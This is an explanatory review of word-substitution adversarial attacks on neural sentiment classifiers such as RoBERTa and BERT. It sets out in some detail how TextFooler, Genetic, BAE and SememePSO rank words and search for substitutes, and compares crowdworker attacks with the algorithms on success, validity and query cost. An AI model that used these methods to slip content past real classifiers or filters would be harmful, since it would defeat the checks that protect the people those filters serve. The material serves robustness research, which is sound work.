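# Using human attack strategies to improve automated attacks on text classifiers and the classifiers' robustness

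## How automated attacks on text classifiers work

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or film reviews into positive and negative. Most current classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. They often classify nine in ten ordinary texts correctly but still fail when someone swaps a word or two. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to cause such a failure. People attack classifiers by hand, for instance to get an insult past a comment filter. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also built algorithms that generate attacks, partly to measure how fragile classifiers are and partly to produce training data that might make them more robust.

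*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that people need far fewer tries than algorithms to fool a classifier. This is the main reason for proposals to build human habits, such as choosing close synonyms or changing words that carry sentiment, into automated attacks. Whether this helps depends on what the algorithms already do, since some have chosen close synonyms from the start.

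The writer of one review from that experiment marvels that big-name stars could appear in "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen". The target classifier, meaning the model under attack, was RoBERTa, a neural network that the researchers had trained further on reviews from the film site IMDb. It correctly labelled the review negative. An algorithm then replaced "dullest" with "neatest", and the label changed to positive. Readers who rated the altered review still found it very negative. The altered review is therefore an adversarial example, which is a text altered so that the target classifier gets it wrong while a reader would still give it the original label.

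The algorithm found "neatest" without access to RoBERTa's inner workings. It submitted versions of the review and received a label and a confidence score for each. Each submission is called a query. An attack's efficiency is usually measured by the number of queries it makes, since a real service can charge for queries or cap them. An attacker can also use queries to find which words matter. The saliency of a word is the change in the classifier's confidence when the attacker removes or masks that word. If the classifier were 98% confident that the full review is negative, and 70% confident without "dullest", the saliency of "dullest" would be 28 percentage points.

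Many attacks find replacements using word vectors, which are lists of a few hundred numbers that represent each word's meaning based on the contexts in which it occurs. The cosine distance between two words with vectors u and v is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, 1 − (u·v)/(|u||v|), and a smaller distance means the words are more similar. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, notes that ordinary word vectors place antonyms such as "fast" and "slow" close together because they occur in much the same contexts. This matters a great deal for sentiment. A correction called counter-fitting pulls synonyms together and pushes merely related words apart, so that nearby words are more likely to be synonyms.

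### The four parts of an attack

Published attacks are more similar than they look. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes an open-source library that implements sixteen of them using four kinds of interchangeable parts.

The goal defines what counts as success. For a two-class film-review classifier, that is the other label; with more classes, an attacker can aim for one particular wrong label or accept any. The constraints define which altered texts are allowed, for example by requiring that a substitute have the same part of speech as the original word, or that no more than a fifth of the words change. The source of substitutes, which Morris and colleagues call the transformation, proposes candidates for each position. It can be a thesaurus, nearby word vectors or a language model's guesses. The search decides which combinations to try, because there are too many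 to try them all. If twenty words of a review have ten substitutes each, there are 11 to the power of 20 possible versions, or about 7 × 10^20.

Mozes and colleagues used the four algorithms below as word-substitution attacks, which can replace single words but not add, delete or reorder them. All four have the same goal but differ in the other three parts. The library's versions, which Mozes and colleagues ran with default settings, sometimes differ from those in the original papers.

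### TextFooler

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduces TextFooler, an attack that first finds the words that most influence the classifier's prediction, then replaces them one at a time.

The algorithm first deletes each word in turn and queries the classifier. A word's saliency is the drop in confidence in the correct label. If the deletion flips the prediction, the algorithm adds the rise in confidence in the wrong label to the word's saliency, which puts such words at the top. It then discards stop words such as "the" and starts with the most salient word that remains.

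For that word, the algorithm collects up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in the counter-fitted vector space. It drops those with a different part of speech and tries each remaining candidate in the text. It then uses a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole passage into a single vector, to compare the new text with the old, and discards candidates that change the passage too much. This check removes many poor substitutions. Without it, the algorithm changed a description of animated faces from "very expressive" to "very diction". With the check, it chose "very affective", which is odd but keeps the adjective.

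The classifier scores the remaining candidates. If any flip the label, the algorithm picks the one closest to the original text and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves to the next word. This kind of search is called greedy because it takes the best available step each time and never revisits earlier choices.

In the dull-film review, whose label flipped, one replacement was "neatest" for "dullest". The two words are not synonyms. The library's version of TextFooler accepts a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, instead of 0.7, so it allows replacements that are less similar to the original word. This may be why it allowed "neatest".

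Ranking the words accounts for much of the attack's success. When Jin and colleagues replaced randomly chosen words instead, with everything else unchanged, BERT, an earlier relative of RoBERTa, still classified 68.3% of short film reviews correctly under attack, compared with 11.5% when the words were ranked. Longer texts take more queries to attack. Attacks on BERT took an average of 166 queries for reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 for reviews of about 215.

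### Genetic

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) modeled their search algorithm, usually known as Genetic, on natural selection. It keeps sixty altered versions of a text at once and combines the most promising to make new ones.

To make a single edit, the algorithm picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in the counter-fitted space and skipping articles and prepositions. It finds the word's eight nearest neighbours by Euclidean (straight-line) distance, because cosine distance had brought no noticeable improvement. It then uses a language model to select the four that best fit the surrounding words. The target classifier scores the text with each of these four, and the algorithm replaces the original word with the one that most raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong label.

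The first generation consists of 60 versions of the original text, each with one such edit. The fitness of each version is the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. If the fittest version flips the prediction, the attack ends. Otherwise, that version passes unchanged into the next generation, and the algorithm creates 59 children to fill the remaining places. For each child, it picks two parents at random, favoring fitter versions, then takes each word from one parent or the other at random and applies one more edit. The attack runs for up to 20 generations. An attack on a film review counts as a failure if it changes more than 20% of the words. Each new version requires up to four queries to the classifier, so a single generation can require around 240.

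Alzantot and colleagues changed the classifier's label on 97% of the IMDb reviews they attacked when they bred a population of edited versions of each review, compared with 52% when they applied the same edits greedily, without a population.

The algorithm does not use saliency to choose which words to change, as the dull-film review illustrates. In the quoted passage, it changed "name" to "naming", "movies" to "cinema" and "ever seen" to "always observed", but it did not change "dullest", and the classifier still labelled the review negative. Mozes and colleagues had used a faster variant with a stricter language-model check, which Morris and colleagues expect to succeed less often than the original.

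### BAE

A word's vector is the same in every sentence, so "poor" has the same neighbours whether the text is about service or people. An attack that replaces words with their neighbours may therefore change "the service was poor" to "the service was broke". *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) addresses this by taking substitutes from BERT, a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides.

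BAE ranks words by saliency, much as TextFooler does. It then hides the top-ranked word and uses BERT to predict the 50 most likely replacements. These replacements are usually fluent, but they can change the meaning. For example, if "good" is hidden in "the food was good", "bad" fits just as well. Two filters are meant to catch such cases. One requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between the sentence vectors before and after the change, and the other requires the replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word. BAE then searches as TextFooler does. If any of the remaining replacements flip the label, it picks the one closest to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the most damaging one and moves on to the next word.

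Garg and Ramakrishnan also describe versions that insert words. Mozes and colleagues ran BAE-R, the only version that is a word-substitution attack. On the dull-film review, it produced "one of the liest movies" and still flipped the label. "Liest" is probably a word fragment, since BERT's vocabulary contains fragments as well as whole words.

### SememePSO

Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, changed both the source of substitutes and the search.

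SememePSO finds substitutes using sememes, which linguists define as the smallest units of meaning. A database called HowNet labels more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with combinations of about 2,000 sememes, separately for each sense of a word. SememePSO can replace one word with another if they have the same part of speech and some sense of the first has exactly the same labels as some sense of the second. This yields 11 to 14 substitutes per word on average, compared with between three and four from a thesaurus or filtered word vectors, but the substitutes are not always synonyms. For "pie", the thesaurus WordNet has no synonym, while HowNet yields cheese, popcorn, ham and dozens of other foods. Zang and colleagues count many of these as appropriate, but although they preserve the sentiment of a review, they change which food it describes.

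The search is particle swarm optimisation, a method modelled on flocking birds. Each of 60 particles is one version of the text, and it starts as the original with one randomly replaced word. A particle's score is the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. The algorithm remembers the best version each particle has reached and the best that the whole swarm has reached, and it stops as soon as any version flips the prediction. Until then it repeats three steps, for at most 20 rounds:

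1. It updates a number for every word position, the velocity, by the rule v ← ωv + (1 − ω)(a + b). Here a is +1 if the particle's current word matches its own best version and −1 if not, and b does the same for the swarm's best version. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the run, so earlier velocities count for less and less.
2. It decides at random whether the particle moves towards its own best version, and then whether it moves towards the swarm's. The first probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the run and the second rises from 0.2 to 0.8. If the particle moves, each word changes with probability 1/(1 + e^−v).
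3. It may replace one more word at random. The probability is 1 minus twice the share of words already changed, so it reaches zero once half the text differs from the original.

The particles therefore explore separately at first and converge later. Zang and colleagues combined sememe-based substitutes with this swarm search and changed BERT's classification of 98.7% of IMDb reviews. Sememes with a greedy search reached 80.5%, and WordNet synonyms with the swarm reached 96.2%, so on long reviews the search contributed more than the new substitutes did. In the review of the dull film, the attack changed the description to "one of the deepest movies", and RoBERTa classified the review as positive.

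### Training on attacked texts

The obvious defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked texts to the training data with their correct labels. The altered review, for example, would be added with "neatest" still in it and labelled negative. The papers that introduced these algorithms report rather little benefit from it.

Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 attacked reviews to IMDb's 25,000 training reviews. The retrained classifier got nearly all of the added reviews right but was no harder to attack on new ones. Jin and colleagues did a little better with BERT on short film reviews, where accuracy under a fresh TextFooler attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues replaced the training texts with attacked versions, which they periodically regenerated to target the classifier's current weaknesses. For a small network trained on 3,000 film-review sentences, accuracy under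 TextFooler rose from 2.2% to 29.6%, but accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 77.3% to 61.9%. Guessing between the two classes gets 50%, so the classifier lost more than half of its advantage over guessing on unaltered sentences.

### Why a flipped label is not enough

The main measure of an attack is usually its success rate, the share of attacked texts whose predicted label flips. This includes flips that the classifier was right to make. If an attack changes "the food was good" to "the food was bad" and the predicted label becomes negative, the attack counts as a success even though the new label is correct. The success rate doesn't measure validity, which is whether readers still give the altered text its original label. Validity is separate from grammar and from naturalness, which is whether the text reads as though a person wrote it.

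Validity matters to attackers because a threat that no longer reads as a threat fails its purpose. It matters to defenders because an invalid example goes into the training data with the wrong label. When Zang and colleagues added 692 SememePSO examples to the training data of a film-review classifier, the attack's success rate fell by 2.9 percentage points from 93.8%. When they instead added 692 examples that they had checked by hand for validity, it fell by 4.3 points. Both gains are small, but the two sets of examples differed only in quality.

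Automatic constraints do not guarantee validity. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that a version of BAE that also inserts words got higher sentence-similarity scores than plain BAE-R, but human readers recovered the original sentiment from its texts less often. Researchers therefore need people to judge the altered texts, and the early studies used few. Jin and colleagues' two judges gave TextFooler's altered film reviews the same label as the originals in 92% of cases. Alzantot and colleagues reported 92.3% with 20 volunteers. Garg and Ramakrishnan's three annotators correctly labelled 84 to 85% of BAE-R's texts and 79 to 83% of TextFooler's.

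Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger check on nine attacks from the TextAttack library, published between 2018 and 2021. They ran the attacks against sentiment classifiers for two datasets of film reviews and one of Yelp reviews, and kept only the altered texts that changed the classifier's label. Each of 378 participants then read five altered and five original texts, one at a time, without knowing which was which. For each text, they labelled the sentiment and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

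Readers gave the correct label to 71.86% of the adversarial texts, against 88.78% of the originals. They marked 60.3% of the adversarial texts as computer-altered, against 21.4% of the originals. The averages hide a wide spread between attacks:

| Attack | Source of substitutes | Correct label (%) | Marked as computer-altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | none | 88.8 | 21.4 |
| IGA | counter-fitted word vectors | 87.5 | 59.1 |
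| Kuleshov | counter-fitted word vectors | 86.8 | 63.9 |
| TextFooler | counter-fitted word vectors | 85.9 | 61.5 |
| FGA (the faster Genetic) | counter-fitted word vectors | 84.2 | 46.5 |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | 74.8 | 65.5 |
| BERTAttack | masked language model | 71.1 | 63.9 |
| SememePSO | HowNet sememes | 63.5 | 68.5 |
| BAE | masked language model | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| CLARE | masked language model | 55.4 | 55.9 |

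The top four attacks did not differ significantly from the original texts in validity; the other five did. Readers of BAE's and CLARE's texts did barely better than guessing, at 55.4%. According to the library's descriptions, the top four are also the only attacks that draw on counter-fitted vectors, a pattern that Dyrmishi and colleagues did not set out to test. Their search methods have little in common, since two are greedy and two evolve a population. A comparison of nine attacks with different constraints cannot establish the cause, but the source of substitutes seems to predict validity better than the search method does.

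Readers found BAE's texts less suspicious than those of any other attack except FGA, but often took them to mean the opposite of the original. Both results are what one would expect from a model that fills gaps by context, if the filters let antonyms through. They also contradict the results of Garg and Ramakrishnan, whose annotators rated BAE-R slightly ahead of TextFooler. The two studies used different classifiers and only partly overlapping datasets, but the larger study, with roughly 210 judgements per attack, deserves more weight.

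Dyrmishi and colleagues may have overestimated how often the attacks' texts arouse suspicion. They sampled evenly across light and heavy edits, so heavily edited texts may be more common in their sample than in the attacks' normal output, and suspicion rose with the number of altered words. Validity did not vary with that number, so this problem should not affect the validity figures. People who knew exactly how many words a computer had changed identified only 52% of them. All the texts were in English, had at most 50 words and expressed a sentiment, so the results may not hold for longer texts or other subjects.

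## People against four algorithms on film reviews

If automatic constraints let so many invalid texts through, valid word substitutions that fool a classifier might be rare. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* by asking people to make the substitutions, since people can judge whether a substitute keeps the meaning. Like the algorithms, the people could only replace single words.

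### The experiment

Forty-three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, took part. All were in Canada, the United States or the United Kingdom and had completed more than 1,000 earlier tasks, with an approval rate above 98%. They went through four stages, with four texts at each:

1. They wrote a film review with a given sentiment. The classifier predicted that sentiment for 90% of the reviews.
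2. They wrote a review meant to fool the classifier, which got 80% of them wrong.
3. They replaced single words in existing IMDb reviews, without having to keep the meaning or the grammar, and flipped the label of 86%.
4. They did the same with other reviews but had to preserve both, and flipped 49%.

The first three stages were training, and the researchers analysed only the fourth. They discarded two submissions because of technical errors, which left 170 reviews. The fall from 86% to 49% indicates roughly how much harder the constraints made the task. Academic researchers with experience in language processing had a lower success rate at the fourth stage than the crowdworkers.

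The target classifier was a RoBERTa model with 125 million parameters, which correctly labelled 93.8% of IMDb's test reviews. Workers edited a review in a web page and submitted each new version to the classifier, which returned its label and confidence. The page coloured every word by its saliency, computed by replacing the word with a token outside the classifier's vocabulary. Workers could undo their edits or switch the colours off. They started with the shortest review and had to submit at least 15 versions of each review before moving on to the next.

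Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues then ran Genetic, BAE, TextFooler and SememePSO against the same classifier on the same 170 reviews. They recruited separate raters, 120 for sentiment and 120 for naturalness, to score the results from 1 to 5. Each text received 3.55 ratings on average. The raters saw the first version that flipped the classifier's label or, if the attack failed, the version that left the classifier least confident in the correct label.

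The researchers counted a mean sentiment rating below 3 as negative and one above 3 as positive, and dropped 80 texts whose mean was exactly 3. On the unaltered reviews, the mean ratings correlated at 0.89 with IMDb's labels, so the raters were a reasonable check on validity.

### Success, sentiment and style

People flipped the classifier's label more often than Genetic or BAE did, but far less often than TextFooler or SememePSO. Successful human attacks were also the least likely to keep the original sentiment.

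| Attack | Success rate (%) | Sentiment preserved among successes (%) | Words replaced (%) | Loss of naturalness (points) | Texts with more grammar errors than the original (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8 | 58 | 7.5 | 0.50 | 34.7 | 10.9 |
| Genetic | 38.2 | 86 | 6.9 | −0.16 | 37.1 | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0 | 82 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 92.4 | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4 | 93 | 8.4 | 0.67 | 56.5 | 515 |
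| SememePSO | 100.0 | 82 | 5.4 | 0.17 | 22.4 | 140,956 |

The figures for words replaced, naturalness and queries are averages over successful attacks that preserved the review's sentiment. The grammar figures cover all 170 reviews. The algorithms' success rates changed by less than five percentage points when the researchers attacked a second, independently trained RoBERTa, so these rates don't depend on the quirks of one classifier.

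The 58% is the most surprising number here, because the workers were explicitly told to preserve the meaning. When people failed to flip the label, 90% of their texts kept the original sentiment. Many of the successful human attacks probably worked by softening the opinion, in which case the classifier's new label was correct. Consistent with this, successful human attacks moved the sentiment rating by 1.15 points on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.47 for the algorithms.

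The length of the reviews may have helped the algorithms. On the short texts that Dyrmishi and colleagues used, BAE and SememePSO scored far below the 82% they both reached here. A long review usually states its opinion several times, so one bad substitution is less likely to change how a reader interprets it. However, people edited the same long reviews and did worse than the algorithms.

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues found no significant difference in naturalness between successful human attacks and those of any algorithm. This is weak evidence that they are equally natural, because fewer than 50 human texts both flipped the classifier's label and kept the sentiment, and the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for the comparison with TextFooler runs from −0.41 to 0.67 standard deviations, so a moderate difference in either direction is possible. The algorithms' texts are also an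 undemanding standard, since Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers marked most of them as computer-altered.

An automatic grammar checker found an average of 10.8 errors in the original reviews, 11.2 in the human versions and between 11.0 and 11.7 in the versions by Genetic, TextFooler and SememePSO. Only BAE's versions, with an average of 15.0, differed significantly from the rest.

### One review, five attacks

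The review that complains about the dull film, saying "it boggles the mind" that big-name stars took part, is 87 words long. The table shows the changes each attack made to the whole review, with the raters' mean scores. A sentiment score of 1 is very negative, and a naturalness score of 5 is very natural.

| Version | Changes | Predicted label | Sentiment | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | negative | 1.9 | 4.5 |
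| Person | 7 words, including "boggles" → "amazes" and "dullest" → "simplest" | positive | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Genetic | 14 words, including "pop" → "dad" and "neat" → "groovy" | negative | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| BAE | "dullest" → "liest" | positive | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| TextFooler | "dullest" → "neatest" | positive | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| SememePSO | "dullest" → "deepest" | positive | 1.0 | 4.3 |

The person changed seven words, while three of the algorithms changed one each. Most of the seven replacements are sensible synonyms, such as "difficulty" for "trouble" and "delightful" for "sweet", and the result reads almost as naturally as the original. But the person also replaced "dullest" with "simplest", which is a much milder complaint. Readers still found the review very negative, presumably because it recommends the film as a cure for insomnia and ends with the reviewer going back to sleep. In a review with fewer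 such clues, the same substitution might well have changed readers' judgment.

Genetic's version reads the worst. The reviewer advises people who can't sleep to "pop in this movie", and Genetic changed "pop" to "dad".

### How many valid attacks each method produced

The yield is the share of all attacked reviews that became valid adversarial examples, calculated by multiplying the success rate by the share of successes that kept their sentiment. It is about 28% for people (0.488 × 0.58), 33% for Genetic, 35% for BAE, 82% for SememePSO and 92% for TextFooler.

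These figures are approximate because the sentiment percentages leave out texts rated exactly 3. Counting those texts as failures would lower the yields, perhaps most for people, since their edits moved the ratings furthest. With 170 reviews per attack, the gaps between people, Genetic and BAE could be due to chance, but the gap between people and TextFooler is too large for that. People therefore showed that valid word substitutions exist for at least about a quarter of reviews, but TextFooler had a valid one for nearly all of them.

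The remaining argument for imitating people is efficiency. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022), a follow-up by three of the same researchers a year later, centres on this argument. It reports that people used 10.9 queries per example, compared with 140,000 for SememePSO.

### The cost of the saliency display

The 10.9 queries are the versions that workers submitted and exclude the queries used to colour the words, as Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

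To compute the saliency of every word, the web page needs one query for the unaltered review and one for each version with a word masked, so a 100-word review takes 101 queries. The 10.9 submissions bring the total to about 112, nine-tenths of which are for the saliency display. If the page recomputed the colours after every edit, the total would be around 1,100.

*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) gives an average length of 215 words for IMDb reviews. At that length, one word-importance map takes 216 queries, which brings the human total to about 227. BAE averaged 293 queries and TextFooler 515, including those used to rank the words. BAE therefore needed about 1.3 times as many queries as people when the map is included in the human total, and 27 times as many when it is not.

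This correction is fair only if the display helped. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin could not tell whether the workers had used it, and the order in which they replaced words was almost unrelated to saliency. *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) offers some evidence that this kind of help matters. Its interface let people attack sentences from film reviews unaided, with a saliency map that updated as they typed, or with an algorithm's list of candidate words. Unaided attacks had the lowest success rate, but the only participants in this pilot were the two researchers, who knew what they hoped to find. Repeating the 2021 experiment with the colours switched off for half the workers would be a cleaner test.

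### Failed attempts

An average over successes also leaves out the queries used in failed attempts, and half of the human attempts failed. People submitted 17.5 versions on average when they failed, not many more than the required 15, so most seem to have given up soon after they were allowed to. TextFooler failed on one review, so its average includes the queries it needed to flip the difficult reviews that people gave up on.

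A fairer measure divides all the queries by the number of valid adversarial examples. If s is the success rate, v the share of successes that kept their sentiment, and q₁ and q₂ the average queries for a success and a failure, the cost per valid example is

[s·q₁ + (1 − s)·q₂] / (s·v).

For people this is (0.488 × 10.9 + 0.512 × 17.5) / 0.283, or about 50 queries. The same calculation for the algorithms gives the following estimates:

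| Attack | Yield (%) | Average queries for a valid success | Estimated queries per valid example, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, without the saliency map | 28 | 10.9 | 50 |
| People, with one map per review | 28 | 227 | 810 |
| TextFooler | 92 | 515 | 570 |
| BAE | 35 | 293 | 1,060 |
| Genetic | 33 | 3,558 | 19,300 |
| SememePSO | 82 | 140,956 | 172,000 |

The estimates are rough because the calculation applies the published averages to all the texts, although those averages cover only texts that kept their sentiment. The row with the map also assumes that the 170 reviews were of average length for IMDb. Even so, the ranking of people and TextFooler depends on whether the map is included. People used about an eleventh of TextFooler's queries without the map but more than TextFooler with it, unless the reviews averaged fewer than about 145 words.

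### Expensive searches

The comparison with SememePSO looks the most dramatic mostly because SememePSO searches with a particle swarm. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris et al., 2020) compared search algorithms while keeping the substitutes and constraints fixed. With sememe-based substitutes on Yelp reviews, the particle swarm flipped BERT's label in 96.6% of attacks and used an average of 62,346 queries. A greedy search that ranked words by masking them flipped the label in 92.3% of attacks with 344 queries. The greedy search used about 180 times fewer queries for a success rate about four percentage points lower, and it didn't draw on human strategies.

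An algorithm can also skip the ranking and replace words in random order. When Yoo and colleagues used close neighbours in the counter-fitted vector space as substitutes, greedy search made 187 queries and succeeded 33.2% of the time, while random order took 61 queries and succeeded 29.9% of the time. The loss was larger with sememe-based substitutes, where random order lowered success from 92.3% to 72.3%. These tests used different reviews and a different classifier, and nobody rated the texts for validity, so the 61 queries can't be compared directly with 10.9. The result does suggest that, where a modest success rate is enough, an algorithm can do without most of the queries that TextFooler and BAE make.

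### Time

The number of queries is a sensible measure of the resources a program uses, because its other needs are small, but it leaves out the main resource a person uses, which is time. Workers took 111 minutes on average to complete the four reviews of the final stage, or about 28 minutes per review. At a yield of 28%, that is more than an hour and a half of work for each valid adversarial example. The times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 120 minutes, and may include breaks.

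For comparison, Belde and colleagues needed roughly 30 minutes on a graphics processor for each attack run of 1,000 texts. Someone who wants thousands of examples for adversarial training would therefore choose an algorithm over people. But people use fewer queries, which matters when a service charges for each request or blocks accounts that send many near-identical texts.

Such a service would probably also give an attacker less information. According to *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), most real-world classification services return only a label, without a confidence score. The crowdworkers saw the confidence after every edit, so they could tell when they were getting closer. It's unclear how many attempts they would have needed without it.

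### Algorithms on a human budget

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues warn that directly comparing the success rates of people and algorithms could mislead, because people can't realistically make thousands of attempts as algorithms can. They suggest limiting the algorithms to the number of queries people use, but did not run that test.

As they stand, TextFooler and BAE would do very badly in a comparison limited to 11 queries, because neither could finish ranking the words of even a short review, let alone try a substitute. A fairer version would give both people and algorithms the saliency map, without counting the queries needed to produce it, and then allow each 11 attempts at substitution. None of the studies here did this, but several tested attacks under tight query limits.

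*BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest result for IMDb, from an attack that samples substitutions at random. This attack used 125 queries per review and lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 62.8%, a success rate of about 31%. The paper's own attack, also called BufferSearch, records which substitutions lowered the classifier's confidence in earlier texts and skips those that rarely work. It used 502 queries per review, compared with 694 for TextFooler, and lowered BERT's accuracy by about as much. People have similar knowledge from a lifetime of reading and writing opinions, but query counts don't include the effort of acquiring it.

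Progress in reducing the number of queries needed to attack long reviews has been slow. Belde and colleagues used fewer queries to rank words by first finding the most influential sentence and then testing only the words inside it. Against a small BERT variant, this lowered the average from 425 queries to 362 with almost no drop in the success rate. Across six classifiers, their attacks on IMDb still needed roughly 300 to 650 queries in most configurations.

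Automated attacks can succeed with few queries on short texts. *TDOA*, an attack introduced in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025), prepares its candidates in advance and submits only the most promising. With a single query per text, it succeeded 45.5% of the time on a dataset of emotions and 41.4% on one with five grades of sentiment. With five queries, it reached about 69% on both. That is higher than the crowdworkers' 48.8%, and it took fewer queries, but the task was easier. With five grades, any of four wrong labels counts as a success, and changing "positive" to "very positive" is a much smaller error than mistaking a bad review for a good one.

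## What the crowdworkers' word choices show

People needed few submissions to fool the classifier, and their word choices might explain why. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes and colleagues returned to the 170 film reviews and compared the original word with its substitute in each replacement made by a person or an algorithm. They analysed only the altered texts that kept their original sentiment, whether or not the classifier's label changed. These texts contain 1,303 substitutions by people and 6,811 by the four algorithms.

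Comparing people with algorithms can show what people do more often, but not whether it helps to fool a classifier, since people may have done it just as often when they failed. Testing that requires comparing people's successful and failed attempts. Even a habit that is more common in successful attempts may not cause the success, because the workers chose their own words and some reviews were easier to attack than others.

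| Attack | Frequency gap (log units) | Substitute is rarer by a factor of | Cosine distance | Sentiment words among replaced words (%) | Sentiment words among substitutes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.47 | 22.9 | 20.7 |
| Genetic | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.44 | 19.7 | 14.3 |
| BAE | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.69 | 16.5 | 4.3 |
| TextFooler | 2.5 | 12 | 0.57 | 19.8 | 14.2 |
| SememePSO | 2.4 | 11 | 0.66 | 21.8 | 20.8 |

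The frequency gap is the natural log of the original word's frequency in the classifier's training data minus the natural log of the substitute's frequency. The next table covers only the crowdworkers' texts and separates those that flipped the label from those that did not.

| Measure | Label flipped | Label not flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency gap (log units) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Cosine distance between the two words | 0.52 | 0.44 |
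| Cosine distance between the two whole texts | 0.043 | 0.031 |
| Sentiment words among replaced words (%) | 23.7 | 22.5 |
| Sentiment words among substitutes (%) | 24.0 | 19.3 |

Mozes and colleagues tested whether successful attacks differed from unsuccessful ones across all five kinds of attack together, not for human attacks alone. They found a difference in both cosine distances, but no difference in the frequency gap or the two shares of sentiment words.

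### Common words

All four algorithms tended to replace words with much rarer ones, while people's substitutes were only slightly rarer on average. If a word occurs 1,000 times in the training reviews, a substitute at the average human gap in log frequency occurs about 550 times, and one at TextFooler's average gap occurs about 80 times. People differed significantly from each algorithm. The human gaps also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.1 log units. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about two in five human substitutes would be more common than the words they replaced, compared with about one in six of TextFooler's.

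This habit probably comes from people choosing words they know and has little to do with strategy. An algorithm takes whatever its source of substitutes contains. TextFooler changed "good" to "buen" and "story" to "escudos" because its word vectors include some foreign words. SememePSO changed "movie" to "cancan" and "film" to "photoshoot". Some of the largest frequency gaps in the human substitutions look like typing errors, such as "i" to "i'am", so the words people chose deliberately may have been even closer in frequency than the average suggests.

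The frequency gap was almost the same whether or not a human attack succeeded. The two algorithms that flipped nearly every label, TextFooler and SememePSO, also used the rarest words. This gives no reason to expect common words to raise an attack's success rate, though it doesn't prove that rare words help, because these algorithms differ from the others in many ways. Common words might make an attack harder to detect, because the detector in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) relies on the frequency gap.

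### Close substitutes

People chose substitutes closer to the original words than TextFooler, SememePSO or BAE did, judging by cosine distance in a counter-fitted vector space. Genetic's substitutes were slightly closer still. Among successful attacks, the average distance was 0.44 for Genetic and 0.52 for people, a significant difference. Genetic is the algorithm most like people in this respect, but it has the lowest success rate of the five attacks.

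The crowdworkers' closest word pairs include "awful" and "terrible", and "could" and "might". One of the most distant is "guard" and "kilter", presumably because someone changed "off guard" to "off kilter". Cosine distance compares the words without their context, so it can be large for a sensible change to a phrase and small for a bad one. For example, TextFooler's closest pairs include "eight" and "six", and SememePSO's include "positive" and "negative".

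Counter-fitting should keep such opposites apart. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016), which introduced the method, attributes its gains on word similarity tests to this separation. But the method needs ready-made lists of synonyms and antonyms, as *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out, so it may miss pairs that the lists leave out.

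TextFooler's average distance is 0.57, even though the library's similarity limit of 0.5 should keep every pair within 0.5 of each other. Mozes and colleagues remark that the distance is surprisingly large for an attack that uses counter-fitted vectors, but don't explain it. They may have measured the distances with a different set of counter-fitted vectors from the one TextFooler uses. If so, the comparison between attacks would still hold, because all of them were measured the same way, but the absolute values would mean less. Repeating the analysis with ordinary vectors gave the same ranking for people, Genetic and TextFooler.

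The distances also leave out pairs where either word had no vector. That removed 24% of the human pairs and 42% of BAE's, probably including fragments such as "liest".

Human judgments of meaning don't follow cosine distance closely either. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether an attack's changes preserved the meaning of a text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On IMDb reviews, TextFooler averaged 3.41 and Genetic 2.70, although Genetic's substitutes are closer by cosine distance. However, the two algorithms attacked different classifiers, and the study used the original Genetic, which lacks the faster variant's stricter language-model check. None of these studies asked readers whether the crowdworkers' substitutions preserved meaning, so the only evidence that people chose better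 synonyms is the distance between word vectors.

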